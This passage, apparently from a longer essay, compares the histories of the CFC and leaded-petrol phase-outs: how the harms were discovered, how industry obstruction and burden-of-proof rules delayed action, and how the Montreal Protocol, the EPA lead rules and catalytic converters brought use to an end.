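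| Physical trace | CFCs, which have no natural source; chlorine monoxide in the hole | Lead in teeth, ice and blood; isotopes |
| Independent researchers | University and government scientists from the beginning | Few before the 1960s |

Most of the measurements that revealed ozone loss were started for other reasons. The British began measuring ozone at Halley for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58, to study atmospheric circulation and improve weather forecasts. *Measurements of atmospheric ozone at the Argentine Islands and Halley Bay, 1957-72* (Farman and Hamilton, 1975) reported the early readings just before the decline became visible. In the early 1980s, when the British Antarctic Survey needed to save money, it considered ending the Halley measurements because nothing seemed to be changing. The first American satellite instrument for ozone,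 launched in 1970, was designed before ozone depletion was a concern, and Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge that its ability to measure the layer near 40 km was good fortune.

Patterson's clean room was even more accidental. Government public health agencies had not built a laboratory that could measure natural levels of lead, and Patterson built his because he wanted to date meteorites. If he had chosen a different method for finding the age of the Earth, someone else would probably have discovered the contamination eventually, since other chemists were also learning to measure trace metals. But the discovery and the American phase-out could easily have come ten years later.

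Planned research played a larger part once somebody had raised the alarm. NASA formed its Ozone Processing Team in 1976, two years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The 1987 flights carried instruments chosen to tell three theories apart, and the Italian refiners changed the lead in their petrol to trace where it went. Needleman's study was deliberate too. The organisers of the American blood survey planned to measure lead, but it was luck that petrol lead fell during the survey.

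Molina and Rowland are the main exception to this pattern. They set out to find what became of a widely used chemical, and they worked out the danger by reasoning before there was anything to observe. They could do this because the work required only published reaction rates and a few months, and they didn't need permission or data from any company. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, publicly raised the equivalent question about lead in 1925. He warned that lead from exhaust would build up so gradually that poisoning would be widespread before people understood what was happening. He had the right idea about the harm but no instrument that could show it to others.

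## Delay: industry resistance, the burden of proof and the cost of waiting

Henderson gave his warning in a speech on 21 April 1925, 48 years before the federal government set its first limit on lead in petrol. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, a scientific review, he also told the audience that the question was whether the government would follow expert advice or let commercial interests put profit above everything else.

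He was describing obstruction, in which companies hide evidence, stop others from gathering it or mislead officials about it. Two other things can delay a society's response to a warning. People with nothing to gain may honestly not know whether the danger is real. A rule may also forbid officials to act until somebody has proved harm, even when the suspicion is well founded. These causes reinforce each other, because a company benefits from doubt when officials need proof, and it can prolong that doubt by paying for the research. They are still worth separating, since more research would have resolved only the honest uncertainty.

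### How long the delays lasted

| Lag | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 44 years (1930 to 1974) | None: public warnings in 1924–25 came before wide use |
| Response | 13 years to the treaty (1974 to 1987); 4 years to the US spray-can ban (1978) | 48 years (1925 to 1973) |
| Completion | 23 years (1987 to 2010) | 48 years (1973 to 2021) |

From the first public warning to the end of use, CFCs took 36 years and leaded petrol 96.

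The response times in the table are not quite comparable, because the 13 years for CFCs is the time to an international treaty and the 48 years for lead is the time to a rule in one country. Within the United States, the first limit on CFCs took 4 years and the first on lead took 48. The completion times are closer than they look, because the United States took 23 years to go from its first limit on lead to the complete ban for road vehicles in 1996, and the rest of lead's long phase-out took place in other countries.

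The starting date makes a much bigger difference. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) traces the first official warning to October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the Public Health Service. The limit came 51 years after that letter, eight years after Patterson's 1965 paper, and six years before Needleman's 1979 study of children's teeth. There is a case for starting in 1979, since *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, a medical review, finds no convincing evidence before then that low-level exposure reduced IQ. The CFC delay also depends on the starting date, and is only two years from the report of the ozone hole to the treaty.

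Counting the delay from an early date measures how fast a society acts on reasonable suspicion rather than on proof. For lead, 1925 is the fairest starting date, because by then leading experts had publicly raised their suspicion with the government, and within a year the government's own committee had asked for the research that could test it. Counting from 1979 would ignore the responsibility of everyone who failed to do that research.

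### The conference of May 1925

Officials at first relied on the companies to determine whether leaded petrol was safe. In 1922 a division head at the Public Health Service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and recommended getting the data from industry. General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to run the tests, under contracts that Rosner and Markowitz found in the national archives. In September 1923 GM asked the Bureau not to give progress reports to the press. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit its manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later it accepted a clause that also required the company's approval. The Bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to each other.

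The Bureau published its reassuring results the day after the fifth refinery worker died, and critics attacked them at once. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, head of the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925.

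Frank Howard spoke at the conference for the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. He called it an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Kettering told the meeting that no other additive could do the job on the scale required. Kovarik shows from company papers that both men knew of alternatives. Midgley had listed alcohol and benzene as knock suppressors in a 1922 paper that Kettering approved, and four months after the conference Howard wrote to Kettering that Standard's benzene blend matched or beat leaded petrol. The alternatives had drawbacks, since alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel, where a few grams of lead would do, and benzene is itself poisonous. But officials could not weigh those drawbacks, because the organisers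 dropped a planned session on substitutes and closed the meeting after one day.

Much of the argument over leaded fuel concerned the burden of proof. In a private letter to the Bureau of Mines, Henderson complained that the authorities had never prohibited anything until it had killed a number of people. He wanted them to keep a product like leaded fuel off the market until its makers had proved it harmless. Most public health officials disagreed. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of the large cities would justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst, a respected hygienist from Ohio, argued that 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings, but this reasoning does not hold for a slow poison like lead.

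Vaughan seems to have held his view honestly. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which the other side did not know. He had secretly passed a labour group's criticisms of the Bureau's study to the government, and he wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the "complete safety" of the fuel.

At the end of the conference the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of university scientists, which had about seven months to settle the matter. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio: 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who used leaded petrol, 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not, and 61 men from factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations governed how companies distributed and used the fuel.

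A study of 134 exposed men was too small to reliably detect a rare harm. If leaded petrol had poisoned one in every thousand people exposed, there would have been about an 87 per cent chance (0.999¹³⁴) that none of the men was a victim. Across the US population, that rate would have meant more than 100,000 victims. The study also included no children.

Honest uncertainty was a large part of the reason for inaction in 1926. Congress never paid for the longer studies the committee had asked for, and Kehoe later wrote that the industry, not the public, should pay for the work to continue. The uncertainty lasted another forty years because the people who could have reduced it left the research to the industry.

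### Kehoe's laboratory

Kehoe was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation while he was a professor at the University of Cincinnati and ran its Kettering Laboratory. At the 1925 conference he said that the companies would abandon the additive if anyone showed it was an actual danger, but not because of opinions. This seemingly reasonable position put the entire burden of proof on people who had no money for research.

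According to Kovarik, Kehoe held that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public is far below that threshold. To find the threshold, Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years. He arrived at 80 µg/dL for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used the adult figure to diagnose lead poisoning in workers until 1980.

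The claim that lead in the body was natural depended on faulty comparisons. In his early work Kehoe compared men who handled the additive with men at the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and took this as evidence that everyone normally carries some, although both groups worked at a site contaminated with lead. In the 1930s he looked for an unexposed population in a Mexican farming village and found lead there too, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery.

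The mistake is easy to see in symbols. Let N be the lead a person would have naturally, C the contamination that everybody shares, and W the extra from handling the additive. Comparing the two groups of workers gives

(N + C + W) − (N + C) = W

The shared contamination cancels out, so the comparison could not measure C, which was what the public needed to know. Patterson estimated N at about 0.2 µg/dL and N + C at about 20, so nearly everything that Kehoe called normal was contamination.

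Kehoe may well have believed his own theory. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it. Others in the industry put pressure on Patterson directly. He lost his research funding, and members of the California Institute of Technology's board of visitors who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to dismiss him. Other funders stepped in, and his work on polar ice continued.

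The industry's attacks on Patterson's work later affected how the EPA justified its limit on lead in gasoline. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the limit, say they thought Patterson was probably right but did not base the rule on his findings. Their main reason was that the findings did not translate into a specific amount of lead per gallon. They also feared that the industry, which had spent heavily on disputing his work, might discredit it in court and get the rule overturned.

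### Making a limit stick, 1971–76

In 1970 Congress gave the new EPA the power to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency first gave notice that it was considering limits on lead in January 1971, and another five years passed before a court decision secured them. Each cause of delay accounts for part of those five years.

Genuine scientific doubt delayed the EPA's rule on leaded petrol by about a year. The agency's first proposal, in February 1972, aimed to keep lead in the air below 2 µg per cubic metre, using an equation that linked lead in air to lead in blood. Independent scientists pointed out weaknesses in the equation. The agency rebuilt its case around the lead that settles in dirt and dust, which children swallow, and proposed the rule again in January 1973. The federal health department was still unconvinced. Its secretary,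 Elliot Richardson, wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some public health specialists also worried that a fight over petrol would take attention from old lead paint, which caused the most severe poisonings.

The industry used these doubts and also targeted the two officials, both in their first jobs. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a post at a much higher salary. Lawyers for the largest maker questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. A delegation told the EPA's administrator that lead was an essential mineral for growth. Opponents said the rule might close as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of it. Bridbord and Hanson are telling their own story, with some pride, so their account of other people's motives calls for caution.

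The EPA issued its final rule only after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, sued for a deadline. In October 1973 a federal court gave the agency 30 days, and it issued the rule in November. Ethyl, DuPont and others sued to overturn it, and in January 1975 a three-judge panel published its decision in their favour, with one judge dissenting. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required the EPA to establish that petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount itself caused a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population.

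The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule in March 1976 by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion in *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976) starts from the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law against endangering people allows officials to act before anyone is hurt.

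Ethyl had a fallback argument, that harm must at least be probable. Wright replied that danger combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. If p is the probability and H the severity, Ethyl wanted a fixed minimum for p, whereas the court let the minimum fall as H rises, roughly

p ≥ k / H

where k stands for the amount of danger that justifies action. The court gave no value for k, and it warned that the EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

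Ethyl also argued that petrol had to be dangerous by itself before it could be regulated. Wright answered that if petrol put 30 µg of lead into a person's blood and food put in another 30, neither source alone would be a threat, but the total of 60 would be. On Ethyl's reading, nobody could regulate a harm that came from several sources.

The opinion explains why the EPA could not have met a demand for strict proof. Cars had been emitting lead at then-current levels for 15 or 20 years at most, so nobody had been exposed to those levels for a lifetime. Lead had reached everybody, so researchers had no unexposed comparison group, which was the flaw in Kehoe's studies. Scientists also could not ethically poison people to test the effects. Some of the evidence became available only through the phase-out. Bridbord and Hanson add that researchers could identify the effects below 10 µg/dL only after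 it had begun, because until then virtually every American child had a higher blood lead level.

Another legal commentary, Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls*, takes the close vote and the deep split as signs that judges found it hard to review action against future harm. The American phase-out rested on one judge's vote for a year, until Congress largely settled the legal question in 1977 by rewriting the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

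### Selling the additive abroad

The trade continued after the American limit. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, puts the worldwide peak in the 1970s and 1980s, when virtually every country used leaded petrol. As rich countries stopped using it, the producers relied increasingly on customers in poorer ones.

The last big producer of tetraethyl lead was Octel, based at Ellesmere Port in north-west England, which renamed itself Innospec in 2006. In March 2010 the company pleaded guilty in Britain and the United States. The British subsidiary admitted conspiring to bribe officials in Indonesia to keep buying the additive. The American parent admitted bribery in Iraq, where, according to US regulators, some of the money went to ensuring that a rival lead-free additive failed its trial. The penalties came to about $40 million, and British courts later convicted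 four former executives.

By then nobody could claim that the harm was uncertain or unproven. Innospec's bribes are the clearest case of obstruction in either phase-out, but they explain only a small part of the 48-year lag in completion, since many countries were slow to change for unrelated reasons.

### The CFC makers' campaign

The CFC industry used some of the same methods after 1974. It hired lobbyists, paid for its own research and called the theory speculative. *Lessons from Ozone* recounts that industry representatives told Congress a ban would cost hundreds of thousands of jobs. But CFC makers never controlled the evidence as Ethyl had, because universities, NASA and other public agencies studied the question from the start.

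DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Fifty years earlier, Kehoe had made nearly the same offer for leaded petrol, a business DuPont had also been in. *Lessons from Ozone* argues that DuPont presumed its conditions would never be met, but this is a guess about motive. Unlike Kehoe's offer, DuPont's promise later worked against the company because people remembered it.

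Consumers turned away from spray cans before governments banned CFCs in them. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* says boycotts in North America and Scandinavia had already pushed manufacturers into replacements when the bans arrived. *Lessons from Ozone* dismisses consumer choice and credits binding law. Emissions stopped growing in 1975, three years before the American ban, which favours the first account on this point. The EPA did not need proof of injury to impose that ban, because it used a 1976 chemicals law that allowed it to act against an unreasonable risk.

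Then the response stalled. Total emissions stayed level until 1984, as producers made up for lost spray-can sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronic parts. In October 1980 the EPA proposed limiting all CFCs, and producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Reagan administration let the proposal drop, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes. Uncertainty was part of the reason, since the National Academy kept lowering its estimate of eventual ozone loss and nobody had yet confirmed any damage.

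Level CFC emissions still did harm, because the gases last for decades or longer and build up in the air. If emissions have grown by 10 per cent a year to a current rate of E, the total released so far is about E/0.1, or ten years' worth at the current rate. Ten more years at a constant E therefore release as much again. CFC use had grown at roughly that pace before 1974, so a decade of level emissions would have roughly doubled the amount that people had put into the air.

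### DuPont's reversal

In September 1986 DuPont and the Alliance announced that they would support international limits on CFCs, but DuPont still did not accept that it should stop making them. Three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the 1975 pledge, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

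The timing strongly suggests that scientific evidence determined DuPont's position in 1988. A DuPont scientist had sat on the panel, so the company could not easily call the panel's findings alarmist. The science explains DuPont's 1986 position less well, because nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole.

Legal liability may also have played a part. A company that went on selling a product after its own scientist had endorsed the evidence against it could expect lawsuits over skin cancer. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because companies seldom publish their lawyers' advice.

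Others think DuPont expected to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The original patents had expired long before, and many firms made the gases, so prices were low. New chemicals would sell for more and have fewer makers, and the limit would remove the cheap competition. This explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to an American law, which would have left its European rivals free to go on selling CFCs. But DuPont had neglected substitutes for years and had none ready for its main markets in 1986. A new product would be profitable only if governments restricted the old one.

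By 1986 regulation looked likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA in 1984 over its inaction on CFCs, and the settlement committed the agency to a decision by late 1987. The expectation of regulation therefore best explains DuPont's first change of position, and the 1988 report best explains its second. Profit helps to explain why DuPont resisted so little.

### What the lead delay cost

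The best-known estimate for lead comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022). *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports their finding that childhood lead exposure lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of roughly 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points for each of about 321 million people. More than 170 million, over half the population, had had blood lead levels of clinical concern as children. The threshold for concern was 5 µg/dL, the official reference level in 2015. In the 1960s, doctors looked for poisoning at 60 µg/dL or more, so most of those children would have been considered healthy.

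The calculation adds up a loss for each year of birth:

total loss = Σ (people born that year and still alive) × (IQ points lost at that year's average blood lead)

Blood lead levels for children born since the early 1970s come from national health surveys. No such surveys existed before 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from the amount of lead the country burned in petrol. They used published studies of children to convert blood lead into lost IQ points. People born in the late 1960s lost the most, around six points each.

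The people who lost the most were born before the surveys began, so their early blood lead levels are estimates. Blood tests also can't show where lead came from, so some of the 824 million IQ points were lost to lead from paint, pipes and food cans. But the figure leaves out everyone who had died by 2015, and it does not count heart disease.

The strongest criticism concerns the conversion from blood lead to IQ. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), Claire Ernhart, who ran one of the seven studies that Lanphear's group pooled in 2005, objected that the group had used blood lead measured at about the time of the IQ test because that measure had the strongest link with IQ. The link might partly reflect home circumstances that the analysis had not fully allowed for. In *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006), Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied that all the investigators, originally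 including Ernhart, had agreed on this choice beforehand, and that other studies had also found recent or lifetime lead to be the better predictor. Agreeing in advance to use the measure with the strongest link prevents picking a result afterwards, but it still favours a larger effect. If the true loss per microgram were half the estimate, the total would be about 412 million IQ points, or 1.3 per person.

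The estimate measures the cost of using leaded petrol, and the share due to delay again depends on the starting date. If the delay is counted from 1925, it accounts for nearly all of the cost, because hardly anybody had used the fuel by then. If it is counted from Patterson's 1965 paper, the children born in the worst years are still included, but most of those born in the 1940s and 1950s are not.

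American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s, and the EPA designed its rule to cut that by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Each year that litigation delayed the whole schedule would therefore have added roughly 120,000 to 130,000 tons, minus the reduction that cars with catalytic converters would have brought anyway. The estimate holds however the cuts were spaced before 1980, because the extra lead from a one-year delay equals the final annual cut multiplied by one year.

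### Whether the two delays were alike

Optimists answer that the ozone response was fast by the standard of treaties. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning and 28 months after the report of the ozone hole, and it came into force in January 1989. On climate change, the US National Academy of Sciences published a clear warning in 1979, but the first binding international limits on emissions came 18 years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, and covered only richer countries. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since replacing the gas in a spray can is easier than replacing coal and oil. Still, 13 years is quick for governments to agree to act on a harm most of them could not observe for themselves.

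They also say that the two delays differ in kind, which is mostly right. During the CFC delay, public agencies were paying for research, the United States and several other countries had already restricted spray cans, and scientific estimates were changing. During most of the lead delay, one company's laboratory produced nearly all the evidence, and the government had stopped investigating. Obstruction did much more damage in the lead case because it prolonged the uncertainty, whereas the CFC makers could only dispute results that other people published.

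This reply covers the early 1980s least well of any period in the CFC record. DuPont wound down its work on substitutes around 1981, and in 1986 it estimated that it could bring them to market in about five years. Had the company continued, they might have been ready when British scientists published their ozone readings from Halley Bay.

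## Remedy: the substitutes, laws and treaty that ended use

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody was selling a replacement for CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners. Engineers had known how to make knock-free petrol without lead since the 1920s, yet phasing out lead took far longer. Having a substitute ready at the start was evidently neither necessary nor enough for a quick phase-out.

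### A weak treaty that members could tighten

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised only to cooperate on research and monitoring. Talks on limits stalled because each side proposed a rule that it already met. The United States had banned CFC spray cans at home and wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community had spare production capacity and wanted a ceiling on capacity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American proposal would have cost other countries money and Americans almost nothing.

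By 1987 the United States was asking for a 95 per cent cut in CFCs and the Europeans for a freeze, and they settled on a cut of half. Richer countries would hold CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them by a fifth from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. They would also freeze halons, the bromine gases in some fire extinguishers, from 1992.

Halving emissions would not have stopped CFCs from building up. The atmosphere then held roughly 9 million tonnes of CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, and about 1 per cent of it, or 90,000 tonnes, broke down each year. People were releasing around 400,000 tonnes a year, so even half of that would have been about twice the amount breaking down. Sunstein notes that the evidence at the time suggested a 50 per cent cut would keep ozone loss very small, but the models behind it did not include the cloud chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole.

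The treaty worked because its members could tighten it quickly. Changes to a treaty normally bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification can take years. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) provides a faster route, called an adjustment, for chemicals already on the list. Someone proposes a new limit at least six months before a meeting, and members try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every member six months after the official notice, without ratification, including those that voted against it. For example, members adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, which took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' official notice, *Montreal Protocol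 on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995).

Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries do have to ratify. At London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, members used both routes at once. The London amendment added two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Copenhagen amendment added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, which companies were selling as milder replacements for CFCs. Meanwhile the adjustments brought the end of CFCs forward:

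| Meeting | CFC limit for richer countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The limits apply to both production and consumption, and the treaty defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

so nobody has to count refrigerators or spray cans. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80. From 1993, however, exports to countries outside the treaty no longer came off the total. If the 30 tonnes had gone to non-members, the same country would have consumed 110. The treaty also weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys, and this lets a country cut whichever gas in a group is cheapest to give up. Its definition of production leaves out feedstock, the gas that factories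 use up in making other chemicals.

### Making it costly to stay out

A country that gives up CFCs pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. If each country would rather let the others do the work, none of them acts, a problem game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty solved this problem through its trade rules. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products containing CFCs.

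A simplified model shows how such a ban works. Say that giving up CFCs costs a country c and that its own cut brings it a benefit b, which is smaller than c. Let G be the value to it of trading CFCs and CFC products with the whole world, and let s be the share of the world market inside the treaty. A member can trade with the share s and a non-member with the remaining 1 − s. Joining is better when

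b − c + sG > (1 − s)G

which rearranges to

s > 1/2 + (c − b)/(2G)

If c − b is 2 and G is 10, joining is worthwhile once members make up more than 60 per cent of the market. Below that, each country is better off staying out. It is stable for all countries to stay out and also for all to join, and the difficulty is getting from the first outcome to the second. The ban also has to threaten enough trade. If G were only 1, the threshold would be 150 per cent, so joining would never be worthwhile.

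The treaty could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so its members made up most of the market from the start. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes, in Barrett's terms, how the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until the rest had little choice but to join.

A threat to cut off trade works only if others believe it. In *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a Policy Exchange pamphlet, Barrett argues that the treaty's threat was credible because members would have wanted to carry it out. Without a trade ban, CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their products back, so members would have borne the cost and saved little ozone. The threat was narrower than its designers intended because experts decided that customs officers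 could not enforce a planned ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent.

Members never had to use the trade bans against a holdout. Barrett takes this as a sign that the threat succeeded, but it also leaves little direct evidence of the threat's effect. India joined in June 1992, six months before the export ban began and two years after members agreed to a fund it had demanded. Either the ban or the fund could have been the deciding reason.

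India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty therefore gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a ten-year delay. This moved their deadline from 2000, the date set at London, to 2010, the year CFC production ended for ordinary uses. The Multilateral Fund, also agreed at London, pays these countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching. If a refrigerator factory needs a $1 million production line to work without CFCs and would have spent $300,000 on new machinery anyway, the fund covers $700,000. Richer countries contribute according to the scale used for United Nations dues, and by 2009 they had paid in more than $2.5 billion.

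Developing countries also have some protection if the money does not arrive. The treaty states that their ability to comply will depend on the funding. A developing country that has done what it can may notify the other members that it is falling short for lack of funds, and they cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the matter. According to Policy Exchange's pamphlet, the payments ensure that joining does not leave poorer countries worse off, while any country that refuses is worse off because of the trade threat.

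Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared problem creates, at best, a coordination game like the one modelled above. Some countries still have to go first, and Barrett's argument does not explain why the largest consumer of CFCs was so eager to do so.

### Why the United States went first

Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. The Reagan administration was divided in early 1987. The EPA wanted deep cuts, while the White House budget office doubted they were worth the money. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that Americans could wear hats and sunglasses. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for strong action. A study by the Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of preventing skin cancer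 deaths far exceeded the cost of the controls, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. An American negotiator later called this study a major break.

The EPA's own figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, were these:

| | No limits | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
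| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits are to health. Without controls, the EPA expected more than 5 million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cataract cases in the United States by 2165. With CFCs cut in half, it expected 200,000 skin cancer deaths and 2 million cataract cases. The last row of the table shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. If it had acted alone, it would have postponed the damage for some decades, but other countries' emissions would have caused nearly all of it by 2100.

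Most of those benefits lie far in the future, so their value depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of gains for each year of waiting. The EPA used a fairly low rate. At 2 per cent a year, a dollar of benefit in 2100 was worth about 11 cents in 1987, but at 5 per cent it was worth less than half a cent, a ratio of about 27. Dividing all the benefits by 27 would leave about $130 billion for the treaty and $50 billion for acting alone, both still more than $21 billion. This test is rough, because the right divisor is smaller for benefits before 2100 and larger for those after, but it suggests that the conclusion did not depend on the EPA's choice of rate.

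Sunstein supports his case by comparing ozone with climate change, where prominent analyses suggested that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States more than it gained, and the Senate opposed it 95 to 0. Europe and the United States swapped roles between the two treaties, so their positions can't be explained simply by one being greener than the other. In a reply to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison understates how different the two problems are, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

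Britain is harder for Sunstein to explain. Its people were at least as vulnerable to skin cancer as Americans, so the same weighing of costs and benefits should have persuaded its government. Instead Britain helped lead the opposition. It exported a lot of CFCs, and the chemical company ICI strongly influenced its policy. Sunstein suggests that European governments may not have understood their own costs and benefits. By 1990 ICI saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community was pushing for a complete phase-out by 2000. Overall national interest seems to explain American policy better than British policy, which followed ICI's interest until that interest changed.

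Barrett's and Sunstein's accounts of the Montreal Protocol are largely compatible, though they are usually read as rivals. Barrett argues that the treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma, while Sunstein argues that key countries did not face one. The United States and a few others had their own reasons to start, and once they and the Europeans had joined, the trade rules and the fund gave every other country a reason to follow.

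### How the limits produced substitutes

Governments set the 1987 limits without knowing how most industries would meet them. They relied on three expert panels. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from a Canadian research institute, lists the panels' subjects as science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The treaty's members must have the panels' assessments before they tighten a limit. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals. These engineers know whether a substitute works, and companies are less likely to resist a deadline that their own specialists consider feasible.

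Barrett describes a feedback between the panel and the market. Once a substitute exists, the panel can report it and members can ban the chemical it replaces. Companies know this, so a firm that invents a substitute can expect a ban to create demand for it. Kyoto's five-year targets covered whole economies and offered no such reward for replacing a particular chemical.

Electronics was a growing market for CFCs. Manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and US military standards practically required it. In January 1988, four months after the treaty, AT&T and a small Florida firm announced a cleaner made from citrus peel. Other companies then found ways of soldering that left nothing to clean off, and the military rewrote its standards. Some manufacturers could then skip cleaning, which everyone had assumed was necessary.

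According to a summary by the International Science Council (2022), *Fixing the Climate*, by Charles Sabel and David Victor, argues that the treaty began with a "thin" consensus, since negotiators did not agree on how dangerous ozone loss was. Its provisions were not very detailed, the book says, so chemical companies and local regulators had to work out solutions together, and regular reviews showed which ones worked. Victor says people have learned the wrong lessons by overlooking how the treaty's institutions encouraged experiments. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask before acting whether a problem has a cheap solution, because nobody can know until a credible deadline makes people look for one.

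The history supports this for electronics and refrigeration, but less so for spray cans, where cheap replacements such as hydrocarbon gas and roll-on sticks already existed. The new refrigerants needed years of toxicity testing, which companies could begin only because chemists already knew of promising compounds. DuPont also had its own reasons for supporting a worldwide limit. The treaty sped up a search that had good prospects, and a deadline would have achieved less if chemists had not known where to look.

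### The converter and the limits on lead

The American lead phase-out began with the introduction of unleaded petrol, and the health argument came later. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel within five years. Carmakers chose the catalytic converter, in which platinum and palladium turn both pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust coats the metal and stops it from working, and a few tankfuls can do lasting damage. General Motors, which had launched tetraethyl lead, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and by 1970 its president was asking oil companies for unleaded petrol.

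Large petrol stations had to offer an unleaded grade from July 1974. New cars had a narrow filler pipe that only the unleaded nozzle fitted. But unleaded cost more, and some drivers widened the hole or used a funnel to fill up with leaded. In the early 1980s the EPA found that people had put leaded fuel into more than a tenth of the cars designed for unleaded.

The health limits also had a flaw. They applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded, and by 1980 the limit had come down to half a gram a gallon. If half of a refinery's petrol was unleaded, the other half could contain 1 gram a gallon. If 80 per cent was unleaded, the rest could contain 2.5 grams. As drivers bought newer cars, which ran on unleaded, the rule would have let refiners put the same total amount of lead into fewer gallons.

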